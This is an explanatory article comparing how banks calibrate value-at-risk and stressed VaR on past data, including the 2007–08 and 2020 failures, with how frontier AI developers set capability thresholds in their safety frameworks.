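# Are frontier AI risk thresholds fitted to too calm a past? Evidence from bank risk models

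## What are value-at-risk and AI capability thresholds, and how does past data set them?

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the amount of money that a bank's trading losses should exceed on only a stated share of days, such as 1%. A capability threshold is a level of ability in an artificial intelligence (AI) model, usually described in a sentence or two, at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards. Banks took up VaR in the 1990s, and AI companies began publishing capability thresholds in 2023. People use both to decide how much protection to put in place before any harm occurs, and they rely on past data to do so.

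### Bank capital and the VaR figure

A bank funds most of its lending and investing with money borrowed from depositors and other creditors. The rest of its funding is capital, which belongs to the bank's owners and consists of the shareholders' investment and the profits the bank has kept. Capital is a source of funds, and Farag, Harland and Nixon warn against picturing it as cash set aside in *Bank capital and liquidity*, a 2013 Bank of England primer. It matters because it can shrink without the bank breaking a promise to repay anyone. A bank with £100 of assets and £92 of debts, for example, has £8 of capital. A £5 loss would make its owners poorer but leave enough to cover its debts, while a £10 loss would leave it owing more than it owns, and therefore insolvent.

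Banks cover expected losses through the interest they charge and hold capital for larger ones. In the primer's example, a bank lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five of them to default. Charging everyone slightly more than 5% interest covers that loss, but the bank needs capital for a year in which fifteen default. Banks can estimate the average loss from past data, but Farag and colleagues caution that past losses may predict future ones poorly, because shocks change in size and frequency and because banks may underestimate how many borrowers will default together. Regulators therefore set minimum capital levels. For the British banking system as a whole, the benchmark in the Bank of England's *The bank capital framework* is about 13% of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more.

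Besides making loans, large banks hold bonds, shares, currencies and derivatives whose market value changes every day. VaR is used to work out how much capital those positions need. GlobalCapital's *Market Risk Capital* explains the standard that regulators adopted in the 1990s, a ten-day VaR at the 99% level. If this VaR is $100, the bank should lose more than $100 in only one ten-day period out of a hundred. Regulators let banks calculate VaR with their own models. Hendricks and Hirtle (1997), two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, expected this to bring capital requirements closer to the risks banks were actually taking.

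The computation starts from past prices. The calibration window is the stretch of past data from which a model takes its numbers, and the most direct way to use it is historical simulation. An analyst takes today's portfolio, works out what it would have gained or lost on each day in the window, and ranks the results. With a window of 500 days, the worst 1% consists of five days, so the 99% VaR is the sixth-largest loss, as Hendricks (1996), in *Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models Using Historical Data*, sets out. A second method summarises the window in a standard deviation, which measures the typical size of a daily move:

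σₜ = √[ (x²ₜ₋₁ + x²ₜ₋₂ + … + x²ₜ₋ₖ) / (k − 1) ]

Here x is the change in the portfolio's value on a given day, k is the number of days in the window, and the formula treats the average daily change as zero. If daily changes follow a normal distribution, the 99% VaR is about 2.33 times σ.

The choice of window can affect VaR as much as the choice of portfolio. If the typical daily move in the window was $1 million, the second method gives a VaR of $2.33 million. If the window had covered a period when prices moved twice as much, the same portfolio would have a VaR of $4.66 million.

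No window length is obviously right, either. Hendricks compared windows running from 50 days to 1,250, or roughly two months to five years. The 50-day figures swung rapidly, while the 1,250-day figures stayed fairly stable for long periods. A short window tracks current conditions but contains very few bad days for estimating a rare loss, and a crisis drops out of it within months. A long window contains more bad days but responds slowly when markets turn, because the first turbulent week makes up only five of its 1,250 observations. Some analysts compromise by giving recent days more weight. This changes how quickly older days stop affecting the figure, but it can't add events that never happened in the window. All these methods assume that, in Hendricks's words, "the future will be like the past".

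Hendricks also backtested the methods, comparing the forecasts they would have made with what then happened. He ran twelve versions of VaR on 1,000 random portfolios of eight currencies, using data from 1983 to 1994. At the 99% level, only historical simulation with the 1,250-day window reached its target. The other versions covered between 98.2% and 98.8% of days on average. At worst, this means about two extra exceedances a year, which are days when the actual loss is larger than the VaR figure.

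That looks like a small miss, but for most versions, losses on the worst 1% of days averaged 30 to 40% more than the VaR figure, and the single worst loss was typically about two and a half times VaR. Hendricks's portfolios contained no options, and he warned against applying the results to other assets or periods, but his caution against treating VaR as an upper bound applies generally. VaR is the loss at which the worst days begin, and it doesn't measure how large losses get beyond that point. Two portfolios can each have a VaR of $10 million even if one would lose $11 million on a bad day and the other $200 million.

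Expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst X% of days, partly fills that gap. The Basel Committee, which writes the international rules for bank capital, has shifted those rules to this measure, as the definitions in its *Market risk terminology* reflect. But expected shortfall still depends on the window of data used. If it is computed from a quiet year, it averages that year's worst days, which may not have been very bad.

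### Frontier models and their thresholds

A frontier model is an AI model that can perform a wide variety of tasks and whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models of its time. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) use this definition in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* and note that the models it covers change as AI improves. GPT-4, one of their examples, has long since fallen behind newer models.

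A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy linking what its models can do to the safeguards it will apply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of these documents as "if-then commitments". For example, if tests find that a model can meaningfully help novices create and use a biological weapon, the developer will tighten its security, restrict how it deploys the model and monitor use in real time. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports capability thresholds in nine of them, measures to prevent theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in eleven, and conditions for halting development in eight.

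These policies began as voluntary promises, and some of their content has since entered law and official guidance. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they define and assess their thresholds. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to define risk tiers by capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They must therefore describe a dangerous level of capability before they have a model that shows it.

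A company or a legislator can also state a limit in terms other than capability. Koessler and colleagues distinguish capability thresholds from compute thresholds and risk thresholds, and assign each a different use.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It classes general-purpose models above that threshold as posing systemic risk and places more duties on their providers. Compute is easy to measure and developers can forecast it before training starts, but it is a crude guide to danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, points out that better algorithms may allow a developer to build a high-risk system with less compute than people had thought necessary. Koessler and colleagues would use compute thresholds only to pick out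 models that deserve a closer look.

A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI risk threshold might cap how many percentage points a new system can add to the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the ideal kind of limit, because the goal is to prevent harm, but an immature one, because nobody can yet estimate the probabilities reliably. Aviation regulators had accident data and well-understood failures to work from, but frontier AI has few past incidents, so estimates rest mostly on modelling and expert judgement.

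Developers use capability thresholds as a working compromise. One example from the Frontier Model Forum is a model that can provide clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A developer can test for that ability without knowing how many people would try to misuse it, how many would succeed, or how well hospitals would cope. But those unknowns are part of the risk. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) object that capability stands in for risk without any statement of how likely or severe the harm would be, which makes safeguards harder to justify and calibrate. The objection is fair, but it does not remove the practical difficulty that led developers to use capability thresholds.

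### How the past enters a capability threshold

The influence of past data is harder to see in a capability threshold than in a VaR model, because no developer computes the threshold from 500 days of data. Koessler and colleagues set out a procedure that shows this influence. A company first decides how much risk it would accept. It then builds a risk model, which traces the pathways from an AI model's abilities to actual harm. Finally, it sets its capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the limit. For this last step, Koessler and colleagues suggest using data on near misses and small-scale harm, along with methods such as trend extrapolation. The company then bases its decisions mainly on the capability threshold, because tests of ability are more reliable than estimates of risk.

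Koessler and colleagues found that, in practice, companies in 2024 mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. When a company works this way, past experience influences its thresholds through its experts' judgement, and outsiders cannot easily tell which years shaped that judgement.

Developers also compare new models with past models and tools. Many assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other available models and tools already pose, which requires a baseline to compare the new model with. Ziosi and colleagues found developers using various baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models.

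People can use past data to forecast the next change or as a baseline for measuring it, and a quiet period distorts these two uses in different directions. A trader who forecasts next month's price swings from a placid year will expect small ones and take too little care. If the same trader uses that year as a baseline, ordinary swings will look alarming. Likewise, an AI developer who extrapolates from a run of regular gains will expect another regular gain, while one who compares a new model with the tools of a quieter time will, if anything, see a larger difference and respond sooner.

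### A short record, possibly a quiet one

Banks and AI developers therefore both infer what comes next from a short record that may come from an unusually quiet period. According to IFLR's *Primer* on market-risk rules, ordinary VaR uses data from the most recent year, and many years pass without a crisis. In markets, calm means low volatility, when prices move little from day to day. VaR's best-known failure came after such a period, in the trading losses that began in mid-2007.

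In AI, the record is calm when each release improves on the last by about as much as the trend implies, even if the trend is steep. A developer can then plan its next round of tests with some confidence. A jump, meaning a gain in one release well beyond the trend, would upset that plan. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that progress between now and 2030 will slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI systems speed up AI research. Extrapolating from past models covers only the case in which progress continues at its recent pace.

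Other papers also compare AI with banking. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) argues that frontier AI governance faces a problem at least structurally similar to the one financial regulators faced after 2008, when they turned to capital buffers, stress tests and coordinated responses. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) borrows banking's distinction between checking whether a model is accurate on average, on data like those used to build it, and asking what happens under conditions not seen recently.

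The comparison is imperfect, partly because AI thresholds are harder to check against experience than VaR models. A bank can test its VaR model on about 250 trading days a year. At the 99% level it should see two or three exceedances, and ten would be a clear warning. AI developers have no comparable count, because the harms their thresholds are meant to prevent are rare or have never happened. Bengio and colleagues also report that no established mechanism exists for validating developers' decisions about acceptable risk before a release. However, a threshold that describes help with making a pathogen refers to the same danger whether models improve quickly or slowly, so a calm period cannot lower it the way it lowers a VaR figure. The pace of past progress bears more directly on decisions around the threshold, such as how often to test and how far below the danger level to set a warning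 level.

So we have to examine each part of the system separately to see where developers base their thresholds, safety margins and baselines on the record of past models, and whether this leads them to understate the risk of a sudden change.

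## Why did banks' value-at-risk models understate losses in 2007–08?

Banks' VaR models understated losses in 2007–08 because they were calibrated on unusually calm years, they left out some of the risks behind the largest losses, and banks' similar reactions to the first losses helped cause more. The calm calibration period is the best known of these reasons. It explains a good part of why banks' losses exceeded their VaR so often, but much less of why the worst losses were so large.

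### From past prices to a capital requirement

Historical simulation was the most common way for banks to compute VaR. It applies the market moves from each day in a past window to the bank's current holdings. Suppose a bank holds $60 million of American shares and $40 million worth of euros. If shares fell 2% and the euro rose 0.5% on one of those days, the shares would lose $1.2 million and the euros would gain $0.2 million, so the day counts as a loss of $1 million. With a one-year window, an analyst ranks the results for all 250 trading days and takes roughly the third-largest loss as the 99% VaR. A real bank may track several thousand prices and rates instead of two, but with the same window its VaR still depends on two or three bad days.

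The Basel Committee's 1996 market-risk rules, which the BIS (the Bank for International Settlements, the Committee's host) publishes, set minimum standards for the ten-day, 99% VaR. Banks had to compute it daily from at least one year of data, and update the data at least every three months. A bank's capital requirement on day t was then

Cₜ = max( VaRₜ₋₁ , m × average VaR over the previous 60 business days )

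where the multiplier m was at least 3, plus an addition of between 0 and 1 that depended on backtesting.

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996) explains that addition. Every quarter, a bank counts its exceedances over the latest 250 trading days. Four or fewer put its model in a green zone, with no penalty. Five to nine put it in a yellow zone, where the supervisor normally adds between 0.40 and 0.85 to the multiplier. Ten or more put it in a red zone, which adds 1.

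The Committee set these boundaries using binomial probabilities. If VaR covers 99% of days, the bank has a 10.8% chance of five or more exceedances in a year, and only about a 0.03% chance of ten or more. If VaR covers 97% of days, the bank still has a 12.8% chance of staying in the green zone. A single year of data can't reliably separate good models from mediocre ones, so the Committee put an intermediate zone between pass and fail.

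The calculation also assumes that an exceedance on one day doesn't change the chance of another on the next, but in a crisis bad days cluster. The Committee warned in 1996 that a major shift in markets could produce many exceedances in a short time, all for the same reason, and called such errors "inherent in the reliance on past market behaviour". Backtesting couldn't give advance warning of such a shift because it also uses recent data, so a model fitted to one calm year and tested on another will pass easily.

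### What happens when volatility triples

Suppose a portfolio's daily returns follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1%. The 99% VaR is 2.33% of the portfolio's value, and the bank should expect 2.5 exceedances in 250 days. If the standard deviation rises to 3% but the VaR stays the same, a 2.33% loss is only 0.78 standard deviations below the mean. Losses at least that large occur on about 22% of days, so the bank should expect about 55 exceedances in 250 days.

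The multiplier of three absorbs some of this error. A one-day VaR of 2.33% becomes a ten-day VaR of 7.4% when scaled by √10, and the multiplier raises the capital requirement to 22% of the portfolio. But once volatility has tripled, the correct ten-day VaR is also 22%, so the bank has no cushion left for a worse loss or a longer slump. The backtesting penalty does little to restore it, since even the red zone raises the requirement by only a third. The Committee had sized its penalties for smaller errors. Five exceedances in 250 days, for example, imply 98% coverage. With normal returns, a bank needs a VaR about 1.14 times as large to get back to 99%, so the penalty raises the multiplier from 3 to 3.4.

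In practice, VaR rises as new days enter the window and old ones leave. The table below shows VaR for the same portfolio 50 trading days after volatility tripled, assuming the bank updates its data daily. By then, the bank needs a VaR of 7.0%.

| Window | Turbulent share of window | VaR | Days on which losses exceed VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (250 days) | 20% | 4.9% | 5% |
| 3 years (750 days) | 7% | 3.2% | 14% |
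| 5 years (1,250 days) | 4% | 2.8% | 18% |

Once the worst 1% of days in the window are all turbulent, the exceedance rate is roughly 1% divided by the share of days in the window that are turbulent. The rate falls to 2% when turbulent days make up half the window, which takes six months with a one-year window and two and a half years with a five-year window.

Slow updating delays the adjustment further. If a bank refreshes its data only once a quarter, as the 1996 rules allowed, about 63 trading days can pass before any turbulent day enters the window. At a 22% exceedance rate, the bank would have about 14 exceedances in that time, enough to put it in the red zone before the new prices affect its VaR.

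### The record of five American banks

O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, compared banks' VaR figures with their actual trading results in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*. They used confidential daily data from five large US banks. The data cover all the major events of the crisis and, for most of the banks, begin in the early 2000s. Three of the banks used standard historical simulation, a fourth used a version that responded more to recent volatility, and the fifth simulated returns from a fitted distribution. The banks used between one and five years of past market data, with an average of about three years, and the data were on average about a month out of date.

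Before June 2007, when the market for mortgage securities began to collapse, the banks' VaRs were too high. They averaged roughly twice the loss exceeded on only the worst 1% of days, and losses exceeded VaR on at most 0.4% of days. This was partly because daily trading revenue included fees, commissions and interest, which usually add to income, while VaR covered only changes in the value of the bank's positions.

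During the crisis, the banks' losses exceeded VaR on 2.7% to 10% of days, well below the 22% in the worked example, partly because their VaRs started out too high and partly because they rose. Average VaR roughly doubled at all five banks, but at the four with long records, the loss marking the worst 1% of days grew to between five and nearly sixty times its earlier size. The exact multiples depend on a handful of very bad days, but no plausible correction would bring them close to two.

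Even so, four of the five banks passed a simple count of exceedances over the whole period. Their rates did not differ significantly from 1%, because the low rates in the quiet years offset the high rates in the crisis. For example, a hypothetical bank with one exceedance in 1,600 quiet days and 15 in 400 crisis days would have 16 in 2,000 days, or 0.8%, even though its losses exceeded VaR almost four times as often as they should have during the crisis.

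O'Brien and Szerszen therefore also tested for clustering, checking whether an exceedance on one day made another more likely on the next and whether the gaps between exceedances were consistent with chance. Over the whole period, every bank failed the tests. The crisis rates imply between about seven and 25 exceedances a year, so the regulators' 250-day count would also have caught the problem, but only after the bank had taken the losses.

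O'Brien and Szerszen then asked whether a different model would have done better. They built several from each bank's own trading results, using a rolling two-year window. One was a plain historical simulation. Another was a GARCH model, which forecasts tomorrow's volatility from the latest forecast and the latest surprise:

σ²ₜ = b₀ + b₁σ²ₜ₋₁ + b₂ε²ₜ₋₁

Here σₜ is the forecast standard deviation for day t, and ε is the difference between the actual and the expected trading result. The coefficients b₀, b₁ and b₂ come from the past two years of data. After a large surprise, the forecast jumps the next day and then gradually declines, without waiting for turbulent days to fill the window. These are the exceedance rates, as a percentage of days:

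| Bank | Bank's own VaR, before crisis | Bank's own VaR, crisis | Historical simulation, crisis | GARCH, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 3.1 |

The GARCH model did best overall, and its exceedances showed little clustering. However, most of its advantage over the banks' own figures came from banks 2 and 4. The difference was small at the other three, and bank 5's own VaR had fewer exceedances than the GARCH model. GARCH also missed its 1% target at every bank, and after large one-day losses it forecast more volatility than followed. Because it used each bank's total profit and loss, managers couldn't use it to identify dangerous positions.

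In a later version of the study, *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (2017), O'Brien and Szerszeń also covered the years after the crisis and found that the banks' VaRs had become too conservative again. Slow adjustment makes VaR too low when a crisis begins and can keep it too high afterwards. *Value-at-Risk at Commercial Banks Before, During and After Financial Crisis* (2018), an international study, also favours GARCH-type models for the crisis period, in a form that allows for more extreme days than a normal distribution. It attributes the failures to banks' choice of model rather than to the mathematics. That seems a little generous to the mathematics, since the same type of model had exceedances on 7.1% of crisis days at bank 2 in O'Brien and Szerszeń's study.

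### How unusual the quiet years were

A three-year window ending in June 2007 left out both the 1998 crisis that followed Russia's default and the fall in share prices after 2000. In *Why banks failed the stress test* (2009), Andrew Haldane measured how unusual even a ten-year window would have been. Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, compared the decade from 1998 to 2007 with British records, some of which go back to around 1700.

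The long-run standard deviation of GDP growth was about four times as large as in the decade before the crisis. For unemployment it was five times as large, for inflation seven times and for earnings growth twelve times. This affected regulators' stress tests. Britain's Financial Services Authority required banks to simulate a stress of the kind that occurs once in 25 years. In 2007, the worst GDP growth in the previous 25 years was −1.4%, while the average 1-in-25-year outcome over the full record was −3.8%.

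Share prices, by contrast, were as volatile in the decade before the crisis as over three centuries, with a standard deviation of monthly changes of 4.1% in both periods. But the decade lacked extreme months. Kurtosis, a statistic that rises when a distribution has more extreme values, was 3.8 for the decade and 62.3 for the full record. A bank that estimated VaR from the standard deviation alone would have got the same answer from either period. A data window can therefore show typical volatility and still leave out the events that matter most for estimating rare losses.

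Haldane used put options, which insure against a fall in share prices, to show how much this could cost. If the long-run record gives the right price, a seller in mid-2007 who priced them from the previous decade would have charged about 45% too little for protection against any fall from the current price. The error was larger for rarer events, and the seller would have charged nearly 90% too little for protection that began only after prices had halved.

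Haldane called the underlying habit disaster myopia, the tendency to underestimate the probability of bad outcomes, especially rare ones from the distant past. People judge an event less likely the longer ago it happened, and below some point they treat its probability as zero. After enough quiet years, this can look like sensible learning from evidence, which makes it hard to argue against. Haldane thought regulators were as prone to it as banks, and that many risk models had it built in because they needed large amounts of detailed data, and such data were mostly recent.

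The 1996 rules did tell banks to test their portfolios against past disturbances, such as the 1987 stock market crash and the 1992–93 European currency crises. But the formula for a bank's capital requirement was based on VaR and did not include the results of those tests.

*The Turner Review* (2009), the Financial Services Authority's analysis of the crisis, criticised the short observation periods behind VaR, according to the Risk.net article *FSA criticises overreliance on quantitative models*. But longer windows respond more slowly, and O'Brien and Szerszen found that historical simulation did modestly better with one year of data than with two. Both criticisms are right, because banks used one window to estimate both how bad markets could get, which required distant data, and how bad they had already become, which required recent data.

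### Risks missing from the models

The Swiss bank UBS wrote down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008. The largest part came from its "super senior" securities. To make these, banks pooled bonds backed largely by mortgages and divided the pool into layers, so that losses would reach the super senior layer last. The securities had the top credit rating, AAA, and paid very little interest because investors considered them almost risk-free. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), UBS held $50 billion of them before the crisis and wrote off about $21.7 billion.

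The Commission found no evidence that managers had knowingly gambled. The people who built up the position trusted the bank's risk controls and hedges, and added more super senior securities in the second quarter of 2007. UBS did not know the size or nature of its exposure to the American mortgage market until that August.

Banks' models understated losses partly because they were fitted to a calm period. UBS's own inquiry found that the bank's VaR and stress tests rested on five years of "relatively positive growth", as Risk.net reported in *UBS report lists failures in risk management*. The inquiry also found that the bank had not analysed the risks specific to housing and had relied too heavily on credit ratings. More data would not have corrected those failures. If a bank represents a mortgage security by an index of AAA bonds, a longer history gives it a better estimate of how AAA bonds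 behave, but not of what happens to the security when millions of borrowers in the pool struggle to repay at the same time.

The Basel Committee's *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2009) names uncaptured risks as a main factor in the losses and the build-up of debt. Banks had filled their trading books with credit products that were often hard to sell and whose risk VaR did not reflect. The Committee added a capital charge for the risk that a borrower defaults or has its credit rating cut, and set stricter rules for most securities built from pools of loans. It presented stressed VaR, its correction for fitting models to a calm period, as an additional response.

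### Banks reacting alike

Six years before the crisis, Daníelsson (2001) argued in *The Emperor has no Clothes* against risk models' usual assumption that market prices are like the weather, which a forecaster can predict but not change. In calm times some traders buy while others sell, so their actions largely cancel out, but in a crisis they all try to sell the same assets and the statistics of the calm period stop applying. Economists call this endogenous risk because it comes from the behaviour of people in the market rather than from outside events.

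VaR limits can themselves add to losses. Suppose a trading desk holds $100 million of shares with a daily standard deviation of 1%, and its limit is a VaR of $2.33 million. If volatility doubles, VaR rises to $4.66 million and the desk has to sell half its shares. If many banks hold similar shares under similar limits, they all sell at once. Their sales push prices down and volatility up, which forces more sales. Daníelsson believed this happened in 1998, when the volatility of some assets rose from 16 to 40 and pushed many banks over their limits. He also pointed to 1987, when investors who had adopted the same hedging strategy all tried to sell together. Regulation played no direct role then, so this can happen without common rules.

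It is less clear how far VaR limits amplified the crisis of 2007–08. O'Brien and Szerszen found that the five banks' VaRs moved closely together, but only because they all rose slowly, over months. They doubted that such slow changes could have caused the strong feedback the theory predicts. Models that reacted faster might have caused more feedback. A GARCH model keeps VaR closer to current risk, but if every bank adopted one, they would all reach their limits on the same day.

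Even without VaR limits, banks can also harm one another through the money they owe each other and the assets they sell. Haldane calculated that the median risk of loss facing major British banks was around 40% higher when other institutions were also under stress. An ordinary VaR leaves out this added risk because it is computed for one bank at a time.

### How much the calm window explains

O'Brien and Szerszen applied different value-at-risk methods to the same trading results from the five banks. During the crisis, losses exceeded the estimates from historical simulation with a two-year window on an average of 4.5% of days, against a target of 1%. The average was 3.5% with a one-year window and 3.1% with the GARCH model. Making faster use of recent data therefore removed roughly 40% of the excess over the target.

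The choice of VaR method did not distinguish the better banks from the worse ones, either. Two of the three banks with the better records used standard historical simulation, as did one of the two with the worst. The banks' holdings probably mattered more. At bank 2, the largest loss exceeded VaR by 38 times the bank's average VaR for the crisis period, and the GARCH model missed that loss by almost exactly as much.

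Haldane's speech also cites Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, who said in August 2007 that the firm was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations, several days in a row. Even if calm data had led Goldman to underestimate the standard deviation by a factor of three, the moves would still have been more than eight standard deviations. Haldane noted that, under a normal distribution, a daily loss of even 7.26 standard deviations should occur about once in the age of the universe. Too low a standard deviation alone therefore can't explain such days. The models must also have assumed the wrong shape of distribution or left out what was driving prices.

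For some positions the historical record mattered more. Haldane considered a five-year put option, sold in June 2007, that protected its buyer if British shares fell by more than 40%. By early 2009 they had fallen that far, and a seller who hedged the position would have lost about 60 times the original premium. He attributed roughly half of that loss to using the wrong distribution in 2007. The seller could have used a better record of British share prices. UBS's super senior securities were a harder case, because data from an old crisis are useful only if they include prices for something that behaves like what the bank now holds.

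## What did the stressed value-at-risk rule fix, and what did it leave?

The stressed value-at-risk (VaR) rule kept banks' capital requirements from falling as far in quiet years as they had before. Each bank had to calculate VaR a second time, using data from a crisis year, and hold capital against both figures. But banks kept the same models, and the extra capital prepared them mainly for crises that resembled a past one.

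### Two VaR figures instead of one

The Basel Committee published the rule in July 2009, in a package that became known as Basel 2.5. Stressed VaR is the ten-day, 99% VaR of the bank's current portfolio, calculated with data from a continuous 12-month period of significant financial stress. Only the calibration window changes. Banks calculate stressed VaR at least once a week, and their capital requirement is

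Cₜ = max( VaRₜ₋₁ , m_c × VaR_avg ) + max( sVaRₜ₋₁ , m_s × sVaR_avg )

Here sVaR is stressed VaR, each average covers the previous 60 business days, and the multipliers m_c and m_s are both at least 3. The first half is the 1996 formula. With a multiplier of 3, the latest figure matters only when it is more than three times its 60-day average.

Suppose a bank holds the same portfolio throughout, with a VaR of $10 million when the model uses data from a calm year and $30 million when it uses data from a stressed one. The table shows the bank's capital requirement under each rule.

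| Situation | 1996 rule | Basel 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Calm year | 3 × 10 = $30m | 3 × 10 + 3 × 30 = $120m |
| Stressed year, after VaR has caught up | 3 × 30 = $90m | 3 × 30 + 3 × 30 = $180m |
| Stressed year, with ten or more exceedances | 4 × 30 = $120m | 4 × 30 + 4 × 30 = $240m |

Under the 1996 rule, the bank enters the crisis with a third of the capital it will soon need, even before any backtesting penalty. Basel 2.5 raises that share to two-thirds and makes the bank's calm-year requirement four times as high. The requirement at least doubles for any bank whose stressed VaR is at least as large as its ordinary VaR.

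The Basel Committee's *Adjustments to the Basel II market risk framework* (2010) estimated that market-risk capital at large international banks would increase by an average of three to four times. The estimate covers the whole package, including the new credit charges, so stressed VaR accounts for only part of the increase. The Committee told banks to comply by the end of 2011.

### Did it make capital less procyclical?

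A capital requirement is procyclical if it falls in booms and rises in busts. The fall lets banks take on larger positions, and the rise forces them to find capital while they are losing money or to sell assets into a falling market. The Committee expected stressed VaR to help reduce procyclicality.

The requirement rises proportionally less in a crisis under Basel 2.5 than under the 1996 rule. In the example, it rises by half under Basel 2.5 and triples under the 1996 rule. But the increase is $60 million under both rules, because the stressed part of the formula contributes the same $90 million before and during the crisis. Averaging spreads out the increase without reducing it. If VaR jumps from $10 million to $30 million overnight and stays there, the requirement climbs by $1 million every trading day for 60 days.

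The backtesting penalty can make the dollar increase in required capital larger than under the 1996 rule. The Committee based the penalty on exceedances of ordinary VaR alone but added it to both multipliers. A bank with ten or more exceedances therefore needs $120 million more than its calm-year requirement, compared with $90 million more under the 1996 rule. The bank is still safer overall because it started with $90 million more capital.

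Regulators faced this problem in March 2020, when the COVID-19 outbreak caused markets to crash. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) analysed confidential data that banks gave the Federal Reserve. Nine systemically important US banks had 57 exceedances in the first quarter of 2020, an average of 6.3 each, whereas an accurate 99% VaR would have produced fewer than one. Higher multipliers would have added $3.3 billion to US banks' requirements, 9% of the total for market risk.

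Regulators prevented that increase by first letting banks keep their multipliers at their December 2019 level, and later excluding every exceedance between 6 and 27 March from the count. They feared that banks would otherwise cut back on lending and trading with customers, and they thought the exceedances reflected unusual markets more than bad models. Their decision was reasonable, but it means that capital requirements stayed down in 2020 because officials used their discretion to override the formula. Abboud and colleagues still call the combination of current and stressed VaR procyclical.

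### Choosing the worst year

A bank's supervisor must approve its stress period and review it regularly. The Committee suggested that a year covering the losses of 2007–08 would suit many portfolios, but told banks to consider other periods because the worst year depends on what a bank holds. A bank with many corporate bonds would probably have its worst year in 2008, when investors fled risky debt. A bank with mostly long-dated government bonds may have gained then, as investors looked for safety, and lost heavily in 2022, when interest rates rose steeply. If the first bank replaces its corporate bonds with long-dated government bonds, it may need a new stress period.

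The Committee suggested applying each historical price move in both directions as a partial remedy. A bank that would have profited from a fall in interest rates in 2008 then also has to consider a rise of the same size.

Before 2020, US banks almost always used data from the 2008 crisis to calculate stressed VaR, according to Abboud and colleagues. Some large banks elsewhere later switched to more recent data. Risk.net's *HSBC, Intesa incorporate 2022–23 downturn into SVAR models* reports that, for several months, HSBC based its stressed VaR on data from January 2022 to February 2023. The switch implied that the recent turmoil would have been worse for the bank's portfolio than the 2008 crisis.

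Capital One has changed its stressed value-at-risk window far more often than its peers. It made 24 changes in a single quarter and has averaged 17 a quarter since 2020, according to Risk.net's *Capital One changed SVAR window 24 times in Q1*. It still ended that quarter with the window it had started with, the 12 months from 14 November 2007.

Frequent changes of window may mean that a bank is searching carefully for its worst year as its positions change. They also leave investors unable to tell whether stressed VaR fell because the bank reduced its risks or because it changed its window. The bank does most of the searching and benefits from a lower figure, so the rule relies heavily on supervisors to check the choice.

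Even with an agreed window, banks have to decide how to apply old price moves to today's markets. Suppose an interest rate fell from 4% to 3.8% on one day in 2008. That is an absolute fall of 0.2 percentage points and a relative fall of 5%. If the rate is now 1%, the absolute method lowers it by 0.2 points and the relative method by 0.05 points, so a bond's change in value is about four times as large under the absolute method.

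Prorokowski and Prorokowski (2014), in *Compliance with Basel 2.5*, interviewed staff at nine banks and one financial services company about such choices. Most of the firms used historical simulation, with absolute moves for some prices and rates and relative moves for others. They reported few serious difficulties but complained of poor market data and a lack of guidance from regulators. Two banks could therefore hold the same portfolio, use the same stress year and still report different stressed VaRs.

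### What a past crisis leaves out

Some of today's assets did not exist in the 2008 crisis. If a company first sold shares to the public in 2015, a bank that holds them has no 2008 price and needs a proxy, such as a share index. The Committee required supervisors to be satisfied that each proxy had a good track record for the position. A track record from ordinary years is weak evidence of how well a proxy would work in a crisis, when prices that usually move together can diverge. UBS had made a similar mistake when it relied on the credit ratings of its mortgage securities.

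Stressed VaR also has the ordinary model's faults. If the model leaves out a risk, running it on 2008 data won't add that risk. Stressed VaR still doesn't measure the size of the worst losses, and it still assumes that ten days is the right period. The Committee left stressed VaR out of backtesting. In calm years losses rarely come near the stressed figure, so a bank may not learn that the figure is too low until the next crisis.

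The next crisis may also be worse than the last. The S&P 500 index of American shares fell by 12% on its worst day in early 2020, whereas a fall of 6% was enough to put a day among the worst 1% in 2007–09. The extra interest that investors demanded on highly rated five-year municipal bonds rose by 0.52 percentage points in a day, whereas a rise of 0.14 points was enough to put a day among the worst 1% in the earlier crisis.

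These comparisons exaggerate the difference, because Abboud and colleagues compare the worst day of 2020 with a day in 2007–09 that was very bad but not the worst. The S&P 500, for instance, fell about 9% on its worst day in 2008. Some assets, including bonds backed by credit-card debt and commercial mortgages, also moved less in 2020 than in the earlier crisis. Even so, American shares fell further on their worst day in March 2020 than on any day in the window of a bank that used 2008 as its stress year.

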